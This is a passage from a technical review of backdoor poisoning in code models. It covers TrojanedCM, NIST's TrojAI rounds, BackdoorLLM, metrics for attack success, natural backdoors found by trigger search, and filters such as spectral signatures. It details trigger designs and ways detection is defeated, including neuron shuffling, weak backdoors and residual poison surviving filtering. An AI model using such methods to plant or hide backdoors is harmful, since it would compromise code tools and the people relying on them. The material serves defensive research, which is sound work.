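Hussain and colleagues looked for the same shift in code models. Their results table covers 45 TrojanedCM models, 18 of them clean. They plotted only the 27 poisoned models (18 defect detectors and 9 clone detectors). For each model, they drew one smoothed curve per class by averaging small bell curves centered on each weight. In all 27 plots, the two curves lay on top of each other, with no sideways shift.

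To make the signature easier to find, they then trained eight more poisoned defect detectors in which only the final classifier's weights could change. Anything the model learned about the trigger had to be in those weights. Renaming succeeded 61% to 74% of the time in these models, and dead code only 10% to 25%. They again saw no major shift.

Hussain and colleagues suggest two explanations. The code models are larger than the image models in the earlier work, so the backdoor's effect may be spread over more weights. Code triggers are also subtler than image filters and may need smaller changes. The second experiment counts against the first explanation, since the effect could not have spread to other weights in those eight models.

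Two other possible reasons are not specific to code. First, these tasks have only two classes. The researchers who found the signature in image models looked for an outlier, a row whose weights have a far larger sum than those of the other rows. With two rows, one sum is always larger, but neither can be an outlier. Second, according to Reese and colleagues, the signature depends on the features entering the last layer never being negative. This holds for most common image classifiers, but often not for the kind of network that code models use.

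The study concludes, perhaps correctly, that detecting backdoors in code models from weights alone is hard, but it tested only one signature in one layer, and the authors judged the plots by eye. Detectors that learn from many labeled models did much better in TrojAI. In a round on question-answering models, two such detectors, trained on 120 models, reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Reese and colleagues also report that these methods get worse as models grow. TrojanedCM has too few models to train such detectors, so it can't show whether they would work on code models.

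The two papers also describe the clone-detection backdoor differently. In the TrojanedCM paper, the trigger makes the model classify clones as non-clones, while in the 2024 study it does the reverse. Both papers give label 0 as the attack target, so the plots are unaffected. But a tester who followed the wrong description would put triggers into the wrong pairs and get a meaningless success rate.

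### How TrojAI built its tests

TrojAI produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and about half of the models contain a backdoor. The models cover tasks including image classification, language tasks, malware detection and simple game playing. NIST, the US standards institute, divided most of the datasets into training, test and holdout models. It published the training models, kept the test models on its own servers, and withheld the holdout models.

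Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. Nobody outside NIST could inspect the test models or adjust a detector by hand while it ran. Teams could still submit roughly twice a day and learn a little from each score, so NIST used the holdout models to check whether detectors had been overfitted through this feedback.

In the round that Reese and colleagues analyzed, detectors did not score much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had apparently not tuned them to the test models, but they had often tuned them to the training models. Three early entries from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on all the others. Many detectors also failed on models from neighboring rounds, even when the task was still image classification. A public collection like TrojanedCM can't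 expose either problem, because developers can tune a detector on the same 72 models they later test it on.

Some of TrojAI's other design choices would also be useful for code:

- **Decoys.** The image rounds often included training images that had a trigger on the wrong class, in the wrong place or in the wrong color, together with their correct labels. This forced the model to learn the exact condition for the attack. For a defect detector, the equivalent might be harmless assertions that resemble the trigger.
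- **Different starting points.** TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could afford to, because copies of one base end up with similar weights, which makes detection by weights easier. Neurons can also change places without affecting what a network does. In small digit classifiers trained from random starting points, one method's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 when it sorted the weights before comparing them.
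- **Records.** In NIST's data format, each model comes with its training settings, a label for clean or poisoned and, where there is one, the trigger.

Training most code models from scratch takes too much compute, but shuffling the neurons of a finished model takes almost none. A successor to TrojanedCM could include shuffled copies to test whether a detector depends on the original neuron order. A real attacker could easily shuffle the neurons too.

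TrojAI's entry requirements are a more doubtful example to follow. In one language-model round, a poisoned model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. 29 of TrojanedCM's 45 poisoned models would meet that standard, but none of the nine defect detectors with dead-code triggers would.

Reese and colleagues later ran the detectors on models that had failed such requirements. Among question-answering models, weaker backdoors were almost as easy to find as strong ones, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors had scored 1.0 on the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but weak backdoors still matter because an attacker who gets many chances may be content with one that works half the time. A collection of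 trojaned code models should keep those with weak backdoors and report them separately.

### TrojAI's own round on code

TrojAI had one round about source code, NIST's *cyber-git-dec2024*, with 180 models. Each model reads a change to a file in a public code repository and predicts what percentage of the added lines will remain a month later, as a rough measure of quality. The trigger makes the model rate low-quality code as high-quality, which could help a malicious insider get a change past reviewers. This attack is more believable than one that uses `System.exit(0);`, and the trigger would sit in code that the attacker writes anyway.

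Each model in the round passes code through CodeLlama, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose weights NIST left unchanged. A fixed random projection then reduces CodeLlama's output from about 33.5 million numbers to 256, and a small seven-layer network turns these into a prediction. Only this small network, which has about 44,000 weights, differs between models, so the round can't show whether anyone could find a backdoor inside CodeLlama itself.

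NIST has since released all three parts of the dataset, so researchers can now study the models without going through its servers. Because the test and holdout models are no longer secret, a new detector's score on them deserves the same caution as a score on TrojanedCM.

TrojAI's three rounds on large language models were also much smaller than its early rounds. The largest had 147 models and the other two had about two dozen each, compared with more than 1,000 in each of the first four image rounds. So few models are hardly enough to train a classifier on their weights. Over time, the program gave teams fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to encourage methods that work with limited data.

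### BackdoorLLM and a successor for code

Li, Huang and colleagues presented the BackdoorLLM benchmark in 2025. According to Reese and colleagues, it provides a standard repository and pipeline for training and evaluating backdoored language models, such as versions of Llama and Mistral. It covers four kinds of attack: poisoning the data, editing the weights, steering the model's internal states while it runs, and planting a false step in its written reasoning. The benchmark's findings include that backdoors with low success rates can still make a model's safety training much easier to bypass, and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some attacks.

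A pipeline stays useful longer than a fixed set of models because users can apply it to new base models as they appear. TrojanedCM's base models were already small by 2023 standards. But if every group trains its own models, there is no secret test set, and small differences in training can change the results, as the two CodeT5 families suggest.

A successor for code should therefore publish its scripts and training set in a permanent archive, while one institution keeps the test models private. It should also include at least one attack that edits weights directly and one that enters during pre-training, since TrojanedCM has neither. For code generation, the backdoor's target output should be working code with a security flaw.

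This needn't take much compute if the collection uses fewer base models and trains more models from each. Two base models and two tasks, with 60 clean and 60 poisoned models for each combination, come to 480 models. At TrojanedCM's rate of about three hours per model, training them would take around 1,400 GPU hours, not much more than the 1,260 that Le and colleagues used to test one kind of data filter. Larger base models would take considerably longer to train.

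## What does an attack success rate mean without a clean model beside it?

The weakest backdoor in TrojanedCM worked on 43% of triggered functions, but the detector would probably have missed many of them even without the backdoor. To find out how many, a tester has to run a clean model on the same functions.

### How papers count success

The attack success rate (ASR) of a model *f* is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the attack target:

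$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) = y^*\right]$$

Here *T* is the set of triggered inputs, *y\** is the target, and the bracket is 1 if the model's output matches the target and 0 otherwise. Hussain and colleagues define the rate this way for code models. Their version for defended models also requires that the input escape the defense. Neither definition refers to a clean model.

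Papers differ in which inputs they count toward the attack success rate. *BITE* (2022), on poisoning text classifiers, includes only inputs whose correct label is not the target. Without this rule, if the target label were "not defective", every sound function that a detector labeled correctly would count as a success for the attacker. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen and colleagues are stricter and count a success only if the model gave some other answer before the trigger was added. This removes the model's ordinary mistakes, but not any effect the trigger would have had on an unpoisoned model.

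Clean performance is the average score on a set *D* of ordinary inputs *x* with correct answers *y*:

$$\mathrm{Clean}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} s\big(f(x),\, y\big)$$

The scoring function *s* depends on the task. For defect detection it is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, which makes the average ordinary accuracy. Code repair often uses exact match, which gives no credit for a correct fix written differently from the reference. Code search uses the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right snippet comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Summaries usually get a BLEU score:

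$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

In this formula, *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the summary that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for summaries that are too short. BLEU measures wording only, so a summary that drops the word "not" can still score well.

Attacks on code search need a different measure, because there is no single wrong answer to count. The usual one is the average normalized rank (ANR):

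$$\mathrm{ANR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\mathrm{rank}(q,\, s')}{|S|}$$

Average normalized rank (ANR) divides the position of the triggered snippet *s′* by the length of the list, |*S*|, and averages the result over all queries *q* in the set *Q*. A low ANR shows that the attack pushed the snippet toward the top only if the snippet started lower. Chen and colleagues report ANRs of 24% to 32% for snippets that had started "in the upper 50%" of the results. If the starting positions were spread evenly over that half, the average was already 25% before the trigger was added, and most of these attacks did not improve the snippets' rank. The same snippets averaged 47% to 50% after the most effective defense, which suggests that they started near the middle of the list, but confirming this would require the starting average, which is not reported.

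For summarization, the strictest test is whether the model writes the attacker's exact sentence. A clean model will almost never do that by chance, so the baseline is close to zero and the raw rate can be interpreted without it. The same is probably true of TrojanedCM's `System.exit(0);`. However, the exact-match test counts a summary that differs from the target by one harmless word as a failed attack.

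Some tests give partial credit. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that scored forced outputs by their BLEU similarity to the target. Other tests look for a single word, such as "close". These are easier to pass, but the word is also more likely to appear without any attack. This baseline problem is worst for classifiers with two labels, where every misclassified defective function gets the label the attacker wants.

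### Subtracting the clean model's answers

In an invented example, a tester adds a trigger to 1,000 defective functions. The backdoored model labels 950 of them safe, for an ASR of 95%. A clean model, trained the same way on the same data without the poison, labels 400 of them safe. The backdoor therefore accounts for 55 of the 95 percentage points.

Running the clean model on the same functions without the trigger would separate ordinary misses from the trigger's effect on any model of this kind. If the clean model labels 370 of the functions safe, 370 of the backdoored model's 950 errors correspond to ordinary misses, 30 to the trigger's effect, and 550 to the poisoning.

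There are two ways to express the excess. With *f_p* for the poisoned model and *f_c* for the clean one, they are

$$\text{difference} = \mathrm{ASR}(f_p) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c)$$

$$\text{normalized excess} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(f_p) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c)}{1 - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c)}$$

In the example, the difference is 55 points and the normalized excess is 0.55/0.60, or about 92%. The difference is better for estimating harm because it shows how many more defective functions get through. The normalized excess is better for comparing backdoors in models with different error rates, because it gives the attacker's gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

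In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the difference as a metric for text classifiers. They trained clean and poisoned versions of several models, including BERT, and tested both on the same triggered sentences. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Trigger and task | Clean BERT | Poisoned BERT | Difference | Normalized excess |
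|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, movie reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points | 100% |
| Unusual sentence structure, movie reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points | 98% |
| Poetic style, movie reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points | 68% |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 points | 13% |

The poison contributed almost nothing to the 90% success rate in the last row. Shen and colleagues found two reasons why the clean models did so badly. Many of the rewritten sentences, including 21% of the poetic versions of the movie reviews, were unlike anything in the training data. In other cases, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so that the attacker's target was now the correct answer.

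The second reason should matter less for code, because a good trigger leaves the defect in place, but the first probably applies. An assertion about −15 in the middle of processor code is unusual input for a clean model too. It also resembles the safety checks that defective functions tend to lack, which alone might make a clean detector lean toward "not defective".

The normalized excess becomes unreliable when the clean model's rate is close to 100%. In the hate-speech row, only 11.4 points were left to gain, so a random change of one point in the poisoned model's rate would move the normalized excess by almost nine points. The difference should also keep its sign. Shen and colleagues take the absolute value, which would hide a case where the poisoned model gave the target less often than the clean one.

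Such cases are likely once a defense is involved. In the invented example, a perfect repair would lower the ASR only to about 40%, the clean model's rate, and a tester looking only at the raw rate would conclude that the defense had failed. If the rate fell to 5%, the defense might have taught the model to overuse the label "defective", and the tester could only find out by checking the model's performance on sound functions.

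### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some triggers have a strong effect on models that nobody poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these natural backdoors. They examined 56 ordinary models from the internet, built for images, text and other tasks, and found 315 such triggers, at least one in every model. In one model that classified the tone of movie reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the output for 90% of the test reviews.

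Chen and colleagues' study, from June 2026, is a systematic search for natural backdoors in code models. It covers 44 scenarios. Three small models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) each faced twelve attack targets:

- both labels in defect detection;
- the query words "file" and "data" in code search;
- four swaps in summarization, such as "open" becoming "close";
- four swaps in code repair, such as `==` becoming `!=`.

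That makes 36 scenarios. The other eight apply the four summarization targets to StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder.

The researchers found the triggers with the inversion part of EliBadCode, which replaces a variable or function name with a candidate trigger. The search uses the model's gradients to identify the replacement tokens most likely to push the output toward the target, tries a random selection of them, keeps the best one, and repeats. In one case, changing `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT label a defective function safe.

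The table shows how often the best triggers changed the answers of the unpoisoned defect detectors. The study uses the averages to compare defenses.

| Model | Sound function labeled defective | Defective function labeled safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.1% | 57.2% | 37.7% |
| CodeT5 | 2.8% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| UniXcoder | 62.3% | 73.8% | 68.1% |

An attacker who wants to hide a vulnerability would care about the middle column. Given the right variable name, clean CodeBERT missed more than half of the functions it had previously recognized as defective. CodeT5 was much more resistant, and the study doesn't explain why.

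The effects were weaker on tasks where the model writes text or code. Success rates on summarization and repair ranged from about 1% to 22%, with averages of 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. The sixth model, GPT-3.5, was available only through queries, so Chen and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model to imitate its summaries and searched that model for triggers instead. One of the resulting triggers, which changes "open" to "close", also worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases. Two others did not work on GPT-3.5, and the search for the fourth failed even on the imitation.

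These figures can't serve as baselines for a planted trigger because they come from a search for the most damaging name available. An attacker who poisons the data can pick almost any trigger, since training teaches the model to respond to it. An arbitrary assertion should have much less effect on a clean model than an optimized name. In code search, five randomly chosen tokens were far less effective than the optimized triggers. The baseline for a planted trigger has to come from testing the same trigger on a clean model.

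### Do skewed tokens cause them?

Chen and colleagues suspected that natural backdoors come from skewed training data. For each token, they computed the share of its occurrences that appeared with the target, and called the token biased if this share was more than three standard deviations above the average for all tokens. Each of the six CodeBERT triggers they checked, two for search and four for summarization, contained at least one biased token.

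On their own, the five most biased tokens were only slightly better triggers than random tokens. But when the researchers removed one token at a time from the optimized triggers, removing the biased ones had the largest effect. Taking `filename` out of `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` raised the ANR from 31.0% to 40.9%. If the snippet had started near the middle of the ranking, that change undid about half of its rise. Removing the other tokens usually made little difference.

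This is good evidence that the biased tokens contribute to the effect. The effect is less surprising, though, because the biased token in all six triggers is a form of the target word, such as `filename` for queries about files or `Close` for summaries that should contain "close". If a summarizer writes "close" for code that has a name with `Close` in it twice, it has made a mistake that a hurried programmer might also make. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a harmful shortcut and a legitimate clue is not always clear. They give the example of `strcpy`, a C function that often causes buffer overflows and so is a sensible clue for a defect detector to use.

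The analysis also leaves out defect detection, where the success rates were highest. The trigger `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` doesn't fit the explanation very well. In all of Devign, `Token` occurs in two functions, `Operation` in seven and `Choice` in none, so CodeBERT can hardly have learned much about these words from the fine-tuning data.

### Defenses against natural backdoors

Chen and colleagues then tested five defenses against the triggers they had found. These are the average success rates in defect detection:

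| Defense | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Activation clustering and KillBadCode delete poisoned training samples, but there were none here, so their mixed results are unsurprising. DeCE, which changes the training loss, made CodeBERT and CodeT5 more vulnerable. CodePurify, which cleans suspicious inputs, helped all three detectors but still let through 29% of attacks on UniXcoder.

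Unlearning did by far the best on the two vulnerable models, but it had an advantage because the test triggers came from the same inversion tool that had supplied the triggers to unlearn. Chen and colleagues raise this problem, but reply that the triggers reflect weaknesses that existed before the search, and that other search strategies also find strong triggers. The second point seems to count against the defense, because an attacker could use a trigger that the defender's search missed. The researchers concede that such a trigger might work almost as well as it did before unlearning.

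ScanNBT, a new search method, looks for a wider range of triggers. When ten steps in a row bring no improvement, it saves the best trigger so far, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again. For triggers that make CodeBERT label defective functions safe, 93% of the tokens ScanNBT returned were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode. Both searches took about 15 minutes. A defender could make the model unlearn the larger set, then run the search again to see what is left.

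### Are these only adversarial perturbations?

A skeptic might object that none of this should be called a "backdoor". Nearly any neural network has universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes, found by optimization, that make it misclassify most inputs, and researchers have long known about them. EliBadCode's search algorithm comes from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on universal adversarial attacks against language models.

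Tao and colleagues gave a narrow reply to this objection. Universal perturbations, as originally defined, are too small for people to notice and have no particular target label, while natural backdoors have a target and may be plainly visible. This distinguishes the two definitions, but natural backdoors are still perturbations even when they are targeted and visible.

Chen and colleagues reply that universal perturbations and natural backdoors have different origins. In their view, a universal perturbation exploits a model's general sensitivity and need not resemble anything in the data, while a natural backdoor is a shortcut the model learned from real patterns in its training set. The optimization only reveals that shortcut. Their removal test supports this view for search and summarization. The finding that triggers transfer best between models fine-tuned on the same dataset also supports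 it. When they retrained CodeBERT for defect detection, changing one of seven training settings at a time, the old triggers still worked about 40% of the time, so these triggers aren't just accidents of one training run.

The reply is weaker for the defect-detection triggers because their words hardly occur in the data. Some of the 44 cases are probably learned shortcuts and others ordinary adversarial perturbations, but the study has no test to determine which each case is.

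*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, while a planted backdoor can be built to require a secret key. Fixed assertions and variable names used as triggers have no such protection, however, and the baseline measurement is the same whether the effect is called a weakness or a backdoor.

### False alarms

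Natural backdoors are a serious problem for detectors that treat any strong trigger as proof of poisoning. In unpoisoned CodeBERT, "not defective" was about three times as easy to reach as "defective", and trigger inversion relies on this kind of imbalance to detect backdoors. Chen and colleagues' search tool could therefore raise a false alarm about a model they had trained on clean data.

Image researchers ran into this problem years earlier. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied the 552 clean models in an early TrojAI round and found that up to 40% had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. One scanner wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 when it was allowed to look for large triggers.

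EX-RAY compares the trigger with the normal difference between two classes. If a trigger makes the model classify images of class A as class B using mostly features that already distinguish A from B, EX-RAY treats it as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but the scanner then missed up to 30% more of the poisoned models. For code, a similar check could test whether a trigger for "close" is just the word "close".

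The problem persisted later in the program. According to Reese and colleagues, in most of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. They prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "trojans" because "trojan" implies intent.

Even in a poisoned model, a string that reliably produces the target output may not be the planted trigger. In the competition that Maloyan and colleagues describe, organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model and told the teams what outputs to look for. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best search scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target outputs. But its strings scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Evidently, many other strings led to the same outputs. For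 this reason, *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a verification step that rewords and perturbs the input to separate real triggers from other adversarial strings.

No such step can work for every possible backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify pictures with hats as cats. Attackers can also exploit this overlap between triggers and ordinary features. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, built backdoors in image classifiers by amplifying directions that the network already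 used to tell two classes apart. They conjecture that nobody can detect such backdoors in practice.

A more modest approach is to calibrate the detector. The tester runs the same search, for the same number of steps, on several clean models with the same architecture and task, and flags a suspect model only if its best trigger is clearly stronger than theirs. There is some hope for this in Chen and colleagues' comparison, where two planted triggers succeeded almost 100% of the time in defect detection and the best natural one reached 74%. But a threshold of 90% would be above the success rates of all nine dead-code backdoors in TrojanedCM's defect detectors, so the detector would miss each one unless the search happened to find a stronger trigger than the planted one.

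### What an average clean score hides

Average clean performance can stay the same while a model gets much worse at something rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 27 of Devign's 2,732 test functions contain assembly code, and that a defense reduces the model's correct predictions on them from 17 to 0. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points, well within the range of chance. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for a model's general performance occur in only a few training examples. A filter that deletes unusual samples is likely to remove some of those examples.

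The choice of metric can also hide a loss. After unlearning, CodeT5's BLEU score for summaries fell about 6%, from 20.3 to 19.0, while its METEOR score, which also counts synonyms as matches, fell 11%, from 31.1 to 27.7. In code repair, activation clustering reduced CodeBERT's exact matches from 15.2% to 12.8%, a loss of about one in six correct fixes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defenses do not substantially harm the models, but that seems generous in these cases.

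A model with better average accuracy is not necessarily safer. DeCE raised CodeT5's accuracy in defect detection from 60.4% to 67.3%, but it also almost doubled the success rate of the natural triggers.

One simple check is to count the test functions that the model got right before the defense and wrong after it. Two detectors with 62% accuracy can disagree about hundreds of functions. If the new mistakes cluster in one project, coding style or kind of defect, the defense has made the model worse there in a way that average accuracy doesn't show. Devign comes from only two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, so separate scores for each would be easy to report.

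## Does removing most of the poisoned samples remove the backdoor?

Removing most of the poisoned samples often does not remove the backdoor. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi filtered the poisoned training data of code2seq, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body, and then retrained the model. With a fixed trigger, the filter removed 96.9% of the poisoned samples, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 97.4% to 2.2%. With a grammar-based trigger, the filter removed 96.0%, but the retrained model still produced the attacker's target output for 31.6% of triggered inputs. Out of about half a million training samples, the filter missed roughly 800 poisoned ones in the fixed-trigger test and roughly 1,000 in the grammar-based test.

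Researchers often use recall, the share of poisoned samples that a filter catches, as a stand-in for whether the defense worked, because it is easy to measure. Le and colleagues tested how good a stand-in it is across 252 combinations of attack and defense settings, all using spectral signatures on models that summarize Python functions.

### How spectral signatures find poison

In full, the method has seven steps:

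1. Train a model on all of the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through the model and record its internal vector, for example the output of the model's encoder.
3. Compute the average vector and subtract it from each sample's vector.
4. Find the *k* directions along which the resulting vectors vary most. In linear algebra, these are the top *k* right singular vectors of the matrix that has one row per sample.
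5. Give each sample an outlier score, which is its distance from the average along these directions.
6. Delete the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned samples.
7. Train a new model on the rest.

The score in step 5 is

$$s(x) = \left\| V\,\big(R(x) - \bar{R}\big) \right\|_2$$

where *R(x)* is the sample's vector, *R̄* is the average, and the rows of *V* are the *k* directions.

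The method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, who applied it to images, using a single direction. They proved that it can separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors is at least 6σ²/p, where p is the share of poisoned samples and σ² is an upper bound on either group's variance in any direction. The required distance is about 8σ at 10% poison and 24σ at 1%. The method can still work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is hard to find.

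Tran and colleagues also had the advantage of running the filter separately on each class of images, which concentrates the poison. Their smallest attack used 250 images, which made up 0.5% of the 50,000 training images but 5% of the target class. A code summarizer has no classes, so the filter has to search the whole dataset at once.

The usual settings for code are ten directions and the 1.5 multiplier. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi chose ten to balance computation against performance, and noted that adding directions did not always improve recall.

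### What the scores count

Suppose a training set has 100,000 samples, of which 5,000 are poisoned. A filter deletes 15,000 samples, 4,855 of them poisoned, and keeps 85,000, of which 145 are poisoned. Le and colleagues would compute three scores:

- **Recall** is the share of the poisoned samples that the filter deleted: 4,855 / 5,000, or 97.1%.
- **False positive rate** is, in their definition, the share of the deleted samples that were clean: 10,145 / 15,000, or 67.6%. The usual definition divides by all clean samples, which gives 10,145 / 95,000, or 10.7%. Statisticians call the paper's version the false discovery rate. Here it couldn't be lower than 66.7%, because the filter deletes three times as many samples as there are poisoned ones.
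- **Negative predictive value (NPV)** is the share of the remaining samples that are clean: 84,855 / 85,000, or 99.83%.

Computing any of the three scores requires knowing which samples are poisoned. A researcher who planted the poison knows this, but a company filtering its own data doesn't.

None of these scores measures what the retrained model does. For that, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* introduced the attack success rate under defense (ASR-D). The tester filters the training data, trains a new model *f′* on what remains, and then filters the test inputs as well:

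$$\text{ASR-D} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that pass the filter and for which } f' \text{ gives the target}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Measuring ASR-D takes a lot of computing time because every change to the filter's settings requires training another model. Each run by Le and colleagues took an average of five hours on an A100 graphics processor. Researchers can calculate recall and NPV for any number of settings using only the model from step 1.

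ASR-D can also make a bad defense look good, because it counts a blocked test input as a failed attack. If the retrained model still produces the attacker's output for every triggered input, but the filter blocks 90% of both triggered and clean test inputs, ASR-D would be 10% even though the backdoor is intact and the model is nearly unusable.

Something like this may have happened in the paper that introduced the metric. After filtering, the fixed trigger's ASR-D was 8.27% on CodeBERT, 8.28% on PLBART and 8.13% on CodeT5. Partly removed backdoors would probably vary more across three such different models, so it is more likely that about 8% of the triggered inputs got past the test filter and that the retrained models gave the target for nearly all of them. If so, the backdoor survived the retraining, and only the test filter kept ASR-D low.

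The number of poisoned samples left after filtering makes this plausible. The training set had 15,000 poisoned samples. When the filter deleted 1.5 times that many samples in total, it caught about 99% of the poisoned ones, which would still leave around 100.

Le and colleagues say they use the same metric, but their formula divides by only the triggered inputs that remain after filtering, so it excludes blocked inputs instead of counting them as failed attacks. It would be clearer to report the attack success rate on the retrained model for all triggered inputs, and separately how many triggered and clean inputs the test filter blocks.

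### Results for 252 settings

Le and colleagues varied the number of directions the filter used (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50), the share of the data to remove (10% or 15%), and the model that supplied the vectors (CodeBERT or CodeT5). They ran the resulting 28 configurations against three triggers at three poison rates. The attack target was always the same sentence, which says that the function loads from the disk safely, so the clean-model baseline is close to zero.

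The table compares ASR-D under the usual settings with the lowest value that they found.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual settings | Best settings | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% | 70.18 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% | 57.89 |
| Grammar-based | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grammar-based | 5% | 100% | 4.29% | 95.71 |
| Grammar-based | 10% | 100% | 99.02% | 0.98 |
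| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% | 25.27 |

By the paper's count, the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios. In those six, the best settings reduced ASR-D by 41.67 points on average, although in one of them, apparently the adaptive trigger at 1%, ASR-D was 0% with both the usual and the best settings. Over all nine scenarios, the average reduction is 27.8 points. Neither average predicts individual scenarios well, because the effect ranges from no reduction to almost complete removal of the backdoor.

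A defender also couldn't have known which settings were best, because the researchers found them by measuring ASR-D for each configuration, which requires the attacker's trigger and target. So the table shows how well spectral signatures could do with perfect tuning. A typical configuration did much worse, with ASR-D averaging about 73% over all 252 runs.

The individual rates may also be imprecise. The two rates for the fixed trigger at 5% poison match 56 and 16 successes out of 57, and those for the adaptive trigger at 10% match 37 and 13 out of 95. If the tests were that small, the 95% confidence interval for the 28.07% rate runs from about 18% to 41%. Picking the lowest of 28 such rates also tends to make the selected result look better than it is.

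ASR-D varied most clearly with the number of directions. At 1% poison, configurations with ten or more directions averaged 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for those with three or fewer. At higher rates, configurations with few directions did slightly better, averaging 75.9% against 82.2% at 5% poison and 90.1% against 91.7% at 10%, but these differences are within the paper's margins of error of 6 to 12 points. The results therefore strongly support using many directions against rare poison but only weakly support using few against common poison.

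The pattern has a plausible mathematical explanation. If a fraction *p* of the samples is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance *d* apart, mixing the two groups adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance along the line between them, about nine times as much at 10% poison as at 1%. When poison is rare, ordinary differences between functions can easily produce more variance than that, so the trigger's direction ranks low by variance and a filter that uses only one or two directions misses it. At higher poison rates, the trigger's direction should rank near the top, and using more directions mostly adds ordinary variation to the scores.

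CodeBERT's vectors worked better against fixed and grammar-based triggers, while CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones. Removing 15% of the data worked better on average than removing 10%, with an ASR-D of 67.3% compared with 78.4%. Filtering did little harm to the summaries, since BLEU on clean test data changed by at most about one point in the table's scenarios.

### Fewer poisoned samples, but a stronger backdoor

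Le and colleagues report the NPV of their best settings at 5% poison and 15% removal. Applied to a training set of 100,000 samples, these values mean:

| Trigger | NPV | Poisoned samples left | Recall | ASR-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.83% | about 145 | 97.1% | 28.07% |
| Grammar-based | 99.69% | about 264 | 94.7% | 4.29% |
| Adaptive | 99.67% | about 280 | 94.4% | 0% |

The filter had its highest recall and NPV on the fixed trigger, yet that trigger's backdoor survived filtering best. The filter missed almost twice as many poisoned samples with the adaptive trigger, but that backdoor never worked.

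The likely reason is that a model needs fewer examples to learn a trigger that always looks the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* by poisoning very small parts of a training set for Java summarization. In a set of 10,000 functions, most backdoors went from never working to working more than 80% of the time as poisoned samples rose from three to nine. Fixed triggers needed the fewest samples, grammar-based ones needed more, and triggers that a language model wrote separately for each function needed the most. The model-written triggers differ from the adaptive trigger, which renames variables, but both vary from sample to sample.

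So a filter can remove nearly all of the poison and still leave several times as much as the backdoor needs. The amount needed also depends on details of training that have nothing to do with the filter:

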